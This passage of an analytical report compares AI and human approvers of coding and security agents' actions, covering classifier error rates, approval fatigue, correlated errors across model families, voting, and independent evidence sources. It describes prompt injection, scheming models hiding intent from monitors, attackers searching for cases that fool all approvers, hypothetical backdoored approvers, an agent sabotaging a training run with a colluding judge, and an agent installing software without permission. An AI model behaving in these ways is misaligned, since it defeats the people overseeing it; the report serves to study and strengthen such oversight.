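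1. Codex reaches the edge of the sandbox and asks to run an action outside it.
2. The reviewing agent considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.
3. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex can look for a safer way to continue.
4. After repeated refusals, the software stops the run.

OpenAI illustrates the review workload with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Codex ran 9,280 of them in the sandbox, where they needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, people would have had to review all 720 requests.

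Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so it rarely gets in the way of ordinary work. To test how well it stops dangerous actions, OpenAI used synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these and let about one in ten through.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the cases the reviewer allowed were not serious enough to block. A security team might disagree, because deleting a log can be very serious during an intrusion even if it would be minor in a software project.

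OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. If the sandbox already included the tool for disabling accounts, a defensive agent could use it without review.

### Anthropic's auto mode

In Claude Code, the approver is a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block a proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the design in March 2026. The classifier generally checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. It does not check file reads or edits to files inside the project.

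The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, which is where hostile text usually enters. But without this output, the classifier can't tell whether an agent proposing to cancel job "abc123" looked up that name or invented it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier and the agent both read CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, so a bad instruction there could mislead both.

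The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. These were the error rates for the two stages together in March:

| Test set | Number of actions | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real commands from Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False denial | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False approval | 17% |
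| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 1,000 | False approval | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not consented to overwriting the project's history.

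The slower stage reduced false denials from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised false approvals of data theft from 1.8% to 5.7%. That trade-off is reasonable for a programmer who would otherwise be interrupted constantly. For a few high-impact defensive actions, a security team might prefer to use the stricter filter and have a person review whatever it flags.

In March, Anthropic said auto mode did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. On 7 August, it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later, but it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for terminal and VS Code sessions generally.

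The announcement also gives newer error rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, false approvals fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. These attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7% is not comparable with the 17% from March.

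Another test provides little evidence about the approver. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so almost all the resistance in this test came from the proposing model.

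### Two roles, one developer

Claude Code and Codex separate the proposer's role from the approver's, but each takes both models from one developer. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 5 as the approver. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna checked GPT-5.5. Qwen Code used Qwen 3.7 Max for both roles. These pairings do not show whether an approver from another model family would do better.

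The researchers gave each product 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and deliberately left the limits unclear in the requests. They then compared the approvers' decisions with a reference list of what each agent was allowed to change.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions denied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
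| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These results are far worse than the companies' own, mainly because the approvers did not have the rules. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the earlier tool output included the restriction the action violated, such as a rule that the user could delete only their own files. A person with the same information might have done no better.

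When Yang and colleagues added the missing restrictions to the requests, the products approved 8% to 26% of the same out-of-scope actions, and false denials fell to 2% or 3%. Using a stronger model without adding the restrictions did not help in the same way. Codex's false approvals rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which the product treats as a denial. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

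Clear restrictions did not prevent every error. In one run, Codex's approver rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. A policy gate could enforce the restrictions without relying on that judgement.

A security team would therefore probably gain more from writing down its limits than from buying a better approving model. Someone other than the proposer's operator should control those limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, an individual developer's exception can override some of an organisation's block rules in auto mode. The organisation can prevent this by putting absolute prohibitions in a separate list, which the software applies before the classifier runs.

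### How people did on the same commands

Anthropic supported the new default mainly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its announcement, but a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison labels them paid developers, so it is unclear how well they knew the commands they were judging. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

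The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
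| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier and the tester both wrongly approved the other 110, so a human approver of this kind would have added very little.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers missed about 83% near the start. They may have had little reason to care, since the project was not theirs and nothing they valued was at risk. An administrator protecting a live payroll system would probably read more carefully at first, but might also become less careful after dozens of requests.

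Anthropic's comparison also omits how often the testers refused safe commands, so it covers only one of the two kinds of error. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from following plausible setup instructions that install a malicious package.

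Data from real use supports the experiment's finding but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm.

Requiring approval can cost more than it saves if the approver is as inattentive as the average tester. In the earlier example of disabling a company's main login service, approval was worthwhile if the approver caught 80% of wrong proposals. If the approver caught only 13.6% and the other figures stayed the same, approval would cost $14,700 per proposal and prevent $5,440 of expected harm.

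### Approval fatigue

People who approve many routine requests tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they pay more attention to decisions they can understand and care about.

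Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the prompt gave too little information in 31; some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run a setup script may look routine but not show what the script does.

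*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a controlled study that no AI company paid for. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

Participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model decided on eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. People therefore made all of that group's false approvals, and reducing the prompts from 18 to ten did not visibly improve their judgement.

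A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. This postponed most decisions until the assistant was working. Participants then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

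Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, even though the bad actions in Yan's study were less obviously wrong. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. An analyst supervising a mostly accurate defensive agent would be in a situation more like the testers', because bad proposals would be rare.

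Approval fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. For example, if a tired analyst approved 50 server isolations without paying attention, a system that stopped asking because of those approvals would isolate later servers without human review.

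### Why models do worse at judging code

Models did far worse than the classifier's 89% when they had to judge whether code was correct, so that figure is not enough to conclude that AI approvers are ready for most work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models write code for a series of requests and used hidden tests to check whether each result worked. They then paired each of 1,090 wrong implementations with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model wrote them, and could run the code and write its own tests.

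None of the models separated right from wrong well. Seven were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while three were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Youden's J summarises both kinds of error:

*J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1*

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that accepts right and wrong code equally often scores 0.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* |
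|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so it is a less careful reviewer than the table suggests. Each of the three strict models, all from OpenAI, accepted 68–82% of its own wrong code but only 37–52% of other models' wrong code.

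In Cuadron and Gupta's study, the reviewers tested the code in 94–98% of cases, but their tests rarely passed the correct version and failed the wrong one. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that such access may be necessary but is not enough.

The wrong code was probably harder to judge than average, because whoever wrote it had already submitted it as finished, and most of the easily noticed mistakes were gone. All the projects were in Python and many were small, so the exact percentages may not apply to a security team's scripts.

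An approver can often tell that a command is dangerous by reading it, for example because it deletes a database or sends a password to an outside address. The approver then has to decide whether anyone authorised the command, but not whether it would achieve its purpose. Judging code, however, requires working out what it will do in many situations and comparing that with what it should do. The error may be a missing case or damage to a feature that the request didn't mention.

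Approvers of defensive actions must judge both how serious an action is and whether it is right. Any approver can see that isolating 40 servers is serious, but the command looks the same whether the intrusion is real or an administrator is running a planned migration. Deciding whether the action is right means checking the agent's diagnosis, which is closer to reviewing code, and new detection rules, playbooks and patches often are code. None of these studies tested approvers on defensive actions, and the 89% figure probably overstates how well a model would judge them.

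### What a human approver still adds

A person who clicks through a long queue seems to judge dangerous commands less well than a model does, but people often know things that nobody has written down. A colleague may remember that the administrator is moving servers this week, or that the finance department closes its accounts tonight. Missing information of this kind caused most of the false approvals in Yang and colleagues' study. Once someone supplies it, the team can often turn it into a written rule.

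A human approver can also be held responsible for a decision. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that most governance documents still name a person as the approver and nobody has updated them. A company that turns on an AI approver without changing its procedures may not know who is responsible when an approval goes wrong. But making an analyst responsible for hundreds of approvals a day mostly provides someone to blame.

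Legal standing also matters, regardless of whether people or models judge better. A model cannot hold an office, sign for a company or answer to a court, as a person can. Some rules, including NIST's dual-authorisation control, still call for human approval.

These advantages depend on a manageable workload, but none of the studies establishes a safe number of requests. A short queue is not enough, since Anthropic's testers did badly even early in their sessions and Yan's participants missed about 40% of overreach with only 18 decisions to make. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests giving an analyst a few larger decisions per shift. In the 2 a.m. case, the analyst could get one request to disable the account and isolate the 40 servers, with the affected services and the evidence described in plain language.

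An AI approver can remove most routine requests, as Auto-review did when it reduced their number from 720 to three. But if people see only the actions the model refuses, they never see the ones it wrongly approves. Fixed rules should therefore send high-impact actions to a person whatever the model decides. Claude Code supports such rules in auto mode, but they match a command's text, which is less reliable than checking a request with typed fields.

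The organisation can also check whether its analysts are still reading the requests. It could occasionally insert dangerous-looking requests that will never run, as Anthropic's vendor did, and track how often the analysts refuse them. If the refusal rate falls during a shift, the analysts need fewer requests or more frequent relief.

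## Does an approver from another model family help?

Claude Code and Codex each use a proposer and an approver from a single developer, so a flaw in that developer's training could affect both roles. One remedy is to use an approver from another model family. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) calls this kind of design engineered heterogeneity. It argues that running the same prompt twice is not useful redundancy, because a reviewer must differ enough from the first process to notice what it missed. The reviewer may need a different task or independent information, and sometimes a different implementation.

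An approver from another model family reduces mistakes only if it errs on different actions from the agent it checks. Decades ago, software engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, but testing showed that they did not.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used a pair of independently written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

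In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

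The students had been told not to discuss the work, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method might still work, but would be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

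*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five agent products and 23 models to generate 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 predicted. The most common mistake was drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them.

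Using a different agent product reduced the overlap in failures only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-product pairs and 55% of different-product pairs.

A majority vote among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

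### The rate of joint false approval

If an action can run only when two approvers both approve it, the pair's safety depends on how often both wrongly approve the same action. A short formula can express this rate.

Consider only actions that should be stopped. Let *E₁* be 1 when the first approver wrongly approves an action and 0 when it refuses, and define *E₂* in the same way for the second. The averages of *E₁* and *E₂* are the two false approval rates, *p₁* and *p₂*. The product *E₁E₂* is 1 only when both approvers are wrong, so its average is the rate of joint false approval, *J*. From the definition of covariance:

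*J = p₁p₂ + cov(E₁, E₂)*

A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The error correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Substituting this gives:

*J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))*

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. The correlations in the table are the paper's averages, 0.36 for pairs within one family and 0.26 for pairs across families. The error rates are invented.

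| Pair of approvers | False approval rates | *ρ* | Joint false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% and 10% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Same family | 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.24% |
| Different families | 10% and 10% | 0.26 | 3.34% |
| Same family, one approver improved | 10% and 5% | 0.36 | 2.85% |
| Different families, one approver improved | 10% and 5% | 0.26 | 2.20% |

Of 1,000 actions that should be stopped, the same-family pair lets about 42 through. Replacing one approver with a model from another family stops nine more, while halving one approver's error rate stops 14 more. The benefit can disappear if the outside model is slightly less accurate. If its false approval rate were 15%, the cross-family pair would let about 43 through.

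The table keeps the correlation at 0.36 when one approver improves, but a more accurate model may share more of its remaining mistakes with the other approver. Halving the error rate would still help more than changing the model family unless the correlation rose above about 0.43.

Requiring two approvals also increases false denials, because either approver can block a correct action. If each refuses 5% of correct actions, the pair refuses between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their refusals overlap. An approver from another family will probably disagree more often on correct actions too, so its extra protection comes with extra delays.

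### How much changing the family helps

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims. They mainly used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for cross-family pairs. With another kind, cross-family pairs had less correlated errors (0.35 against 0.42) but jointly accepted slightly more false claims (8.9% against 8.4%).

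That increase came from two families that contained only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, both rates were 8.4%. The first kind of probe still favoured cross-family pairs by about one percentage point, but this advantage was no longer clear when the researchers compared models of similar size.

Individual pairs varied far more, with shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A security team would therefore learn more from testing the models it plans to use than from checking that they come from different developers. The exact percentages may not carry over to defensive actions, because the claims came from public datasets and the probes had training that an ordinary approver would lack.

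Earlier studies of written answers also found large overlaps in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

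*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

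The evidence closest to a security team's work comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested approvers on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent. They both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The study had one judge from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and all six pairs, including the three cross-family pairs, shared significantly more errors than expected by chance.

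Replacing one of the judges with ordinary software did much more. Alone, Yang's 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions, more than the judge they replaced. But the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. A large drop in correlation can therefore outweigh a small loss of accuracy, although changing model family seems to produce only a small drop. Jing gives a likely reason why rules and models miss different actions. A model can understand a reworded command that a text-matching rule misses, while a claim of authorisation may sway a model but not the rule.

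The 1.3% figure probably makes the rules look better than they are, because their developers had tuned or corrected them using most of the test cases. On a separate set covering areas such as cloud accounts and databases, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. Adding rules for cloud services then reduced their overall misses by a fifth. The AI judges already caught all of those extra actions, however, and making one approver more accurate helps a pair only if it catches actions that the other misses.

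Measuring shared errors usually requires a set of cases with known answers, which a security team may not have. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial way around this:

1. Write two opposite statements, such as "the maintenance calendar allows this server to go offline tonight" and "the calendar does not allow it". Exactly one must be true.
2. Ask each approver about each statement separately.
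3. Count the cases in which both approvers accept both statements. Each one is a definite shared error, even if nobody knows which statement was false.

After correcting for models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that this method caught 30% to 78% of shared errors in written answers. It cannot detect cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so its count of shared errors is a minimum, and a low count does not show that a pair is safe.

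### Why adding voters reaches a floor

If two approvers share too many errors, a company might add more approvers and take a vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) examines how well this works, using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions.

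Asking one model several times was almost useless, because it made nearly the same errors each time. Models from different families did better but still shared many errors. Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to the same family and making the same mistakes on bad cases, after allowing for ability and the type of task.

Their mathematical model explains why adding voters eventually stops helping. It treats each vote as the result of a hidden score, which has one part common to all the voters and another part particular to each voter:

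*score = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × individual part*

Here *r* is the correlation between the voters' hidden scores. It is usually larger than *ρ*, the correlation between their final decisions. As the number of voters grows, the individual parts of their scores cancel out, but the shared part stays the same. If every model has learned to treat a login from an unfamiliar hosting provider as theft, the tenth model will make that mistake for the same reason as the first.

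With unlimited voters, each correct with probability *a* (above one half), the error rate of a majority vote falls only to:

*Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√r)*

*Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. For pairs from different families, *r* averaged about 0.6. If each voter is right 90% of the time, this gives a minimum error rate of 4.9%, about half that of a single model, even with an unlimited number of voters.

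Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result with nine models from seven families. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth as:

*k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)*

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The first five provided most of the benefit. On one dataset the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two others the best member beat the panel. Kohli's judges assessed how sentences relate to each other, which people often disagree about, so approvers may do better when the right answer is clearer.

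### How many approvals to require

A company with several approvers also has to decide how many must agree. The best number depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the proposer is wrong.

The next table uses the earlier invented costs for isolating a laptop and disabling the main login service. Each of the three approvers passes 10% of wrong actions and refuses 5% of right ones. Each figure is the average cost of mistakes per proposal, excluding the cost of delay. The first three cost columns assume that the approvers' errors are independent, and the last assumes that all three always vote the same way.

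| Proposal | One approval needed | Two needed | Three needed | Three identical approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop, 2% of proposals wrong | $3 | $14 | $280 | $99 |
| Disable the login service, 2% wrong | $10,900 | $1,800 | $14,000 | $8,900 |
| Disable the login service, 30% wrong | $162,600 | $17,300 | $10,600 | $63,500 |

One approval is best for the laptop because blocking a correct isolation costs more than allowing a wrong one. Two are best for the login service in normal conditions. If an attacker plants misleading text and the proposer is wrong 30% of the time, requiring all three is cheapest. The last column shows how much a company can lose by assuming that copies of one model are independent. In the 30% case, the company would expect mistakes to cost $10,600 per proposal, but they would cost $63,500.

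Li and Hai tested this approach by choosing thresholds on half of their cases and measuring the results on the other half. A simple majority vote had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold based on costs, while assuming independent errors, lowered the loss to 52.50, and accounting for the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. Most of the gain came from considering costs, which a company can do before it has good data on shared errors.

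In their model, if approvers make the same mistakes mainly on bad actions, unanimous approval may be a sign of a shared mistake. It can sometimes be weaker evidence that an action is right than a split vote in its favour.

### Evidence in favour of a second family

The strongest direct evidence for mixing model families comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which tested reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

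The reviewers also differed in ability, so the gain may have come partly from using a better reviewer. On the 29 items for which all the reviews worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, about 11 more than independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have missed.

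Claude reviewed the programs slightly better than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4 reviewed the tutorials much better. These results need some caution because Song worked alone and did not manually check the software that matched reviewers' comments to the planted errors. The software may have given Claude too little credit, since it compared comments with answers written in Korean and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

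In a smaller study, a model from another family directly blocked approvals. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built a system that searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem about error-correcting codes. A GPT model, a Claude model and a Gemini model all had to approve each claimed proof. In three of 12 attempts, the Gemini model approved a proof that the GPT model rejected, so a system relying on the Gemini model alone would have announced a solution all three times.

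No expert checked those three disputed proofs, and the researchers did not test whether a second Gemini model would also have rejected them. The study does show a practical problem with using models from several developers. In ten of the 12 attempts, the Claude model returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the software recorded as a refusal. The proof then could not be approved, however good it was, and nothing alerted the researchers.

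Each additional model developer adds a service that can fail during an attack. The approval software should record a missing answer separately from a refusal, and send the request to another approver or a person.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a deployed agent that installed software without permission. An overseer running on a model from another family found and removed the main package during a routine review the next morning. It missed 107 unauthorised directories, which a more detailed investigation found days later. The overseer had not seen the material that influenced the agent, so its success may have had little to do with using a different model family. It was also acting as an auditor and reviewed the installation too late to prevent it.

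In the code reviews by Cuadron and Gupta, the three OpenAI models were lenient towards their own wrong code. A reviewer from another family would avoid some of this bias, but it could still miss the mistake. None of the ten reviewers accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in more than 19% of the pairs.

### Attackers who choose the cases

The error rates in the table of approver pairs are averages over a fixed set of cases, but an attacker can look for cases that both approvers get wrong. Zanolini (2026) makes the general point in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that whoever chooses the case also determines which approvers fail together.

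Repeated attempts make even a low rate of joint false approval dangerous. Suppose an attacker can submit 50 different harmful actions, and each has the average chance of getting past both approvers. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 89% against the same-family pair, 82% against the cross-family pair, and 39% even if the approvers' errors were independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

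*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses a related problem, where a system generates many answers and picks the one that a group of evaluators scores highest. The more answers it generates, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because the evaluators are wrong about it. Making the evaluators more varied reduces part of this effect but does not remove the errors they all share.

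An agent can carry out such a search without being malicious. If it keeps rewriting a refused request until both approvers accept it, it may end up with the version that best exploits their common weakness. A limit on retries, like the one in Codex, is therefore at least as important as an approver from a second model family. The limit should cover the whole incident so that a new session does not reset it.

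A company can also test its approvers against people or models trying to fool both at once. The result would be more useful than an average error rate, but it would cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

### Deliberate misbehaviour by one family

Average error rates can also underestimate the value of an approver from another model family. Relying on them assumes that mistakes are accidents that happen at a steady rate, but a whole family could share a hidden fault that appears only in rare circumstances. For instance, someone might tamper with a developer's training data so that its models approve any log-deletion request containing a certain phrase.

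A test on thousands of ordinary actions would probably never include that phrase, so two approvers from the same family could each have a measured false approval rate of 10% and still approve every deletion that contained it. A second approver from a family without the fault, with the same 10% rate, would stop nine in ten of those deletions. This benefit is far larger than the fall from 4.24% to 3.34% for ordinary mistakes.

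The benefit would be smaller if the proposer were hiding its actions, because the outside approver's 10% rate comes from undisguised requests. The benefit would disappear if both families had the same fault. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record but did not report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection. Models from different developers could also share such an objection if their training encouraged similar values.

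Nobody can estimate the chance of such a fault from ordinary error rates. A company could test for particular examples by secretly instructing a proposer to misbehave and measuring how often each candidate approver stops it. Failing this test would be a good reason to choose another approver, but passing would not rule out such a fault, because a model following instructions may behave differently from one with a fault from training.

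## Does the approver need its own evidence?

An approver from another model family can still make the proposer's mistake if both get their facts from the same source. Human auditors have the same weakness, as a theft from the city of Dixon, Illinois, showed.

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, stole $53.7 million from the city over two decades. She handled all of its finances from 1983 until her arrest in 2012, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012). In 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled, and she moved city money into it through other accounts.

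The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* describes how Crundwell deceived the city's auditors with 159 fictitious invoices that appeared to come from the State of Illinois. On one day in 2009, she paid $350,000 of city money into a secret account, invented an invoice for a sewer project to explain the payment, and moved $225,000 out to pay for a horse. She also collected the city's mail herself so that nobody else would open the account's bank statements.

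In 2011 Crundwell took a long unpaid holiday, and the employee who filled in for her requested all of the city's bank statements, including one for an account the mayor had never heard of. By February 2013 the auditors were facing a lawsuit (CPA Practice Advisor, *City comptroller gets 19-year sentence for fraud; CPA auditors being sued*, 2013).

Crundwell did not audit her own accounts, but she supplied the documents the auditors checked. A second firm reading the same invoices would probably have passed them too. Her replacement found the fraud by reading records Crundwell had not written.

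### A different model or a different source

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the benefits of adding a second model and adding a second source. A commit gate is a checkpoint between an agent's proposal and the system it would change. The gate can let an action run, block it or refer it to a person. An action is unsafe if the conditions it depends on are false when it runs, or if it repeats something that should happen only once.

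The gate in their experiment could use three views of the facts:

- **View A** is what the proposer read.
- **View A′** is a second interface that draws on the same upstream data as A, so a fault in that data can affect both.
- **View B** comes from a separately maintained copy, which can also fall behind but does so independently.

Suppose an agent proposes to change a database's structure just after someone has withdrawn permission for the change. If records A and A′ still show the old permission, two different models can read them correctly and both approve. Only record B would show the withdrawal.

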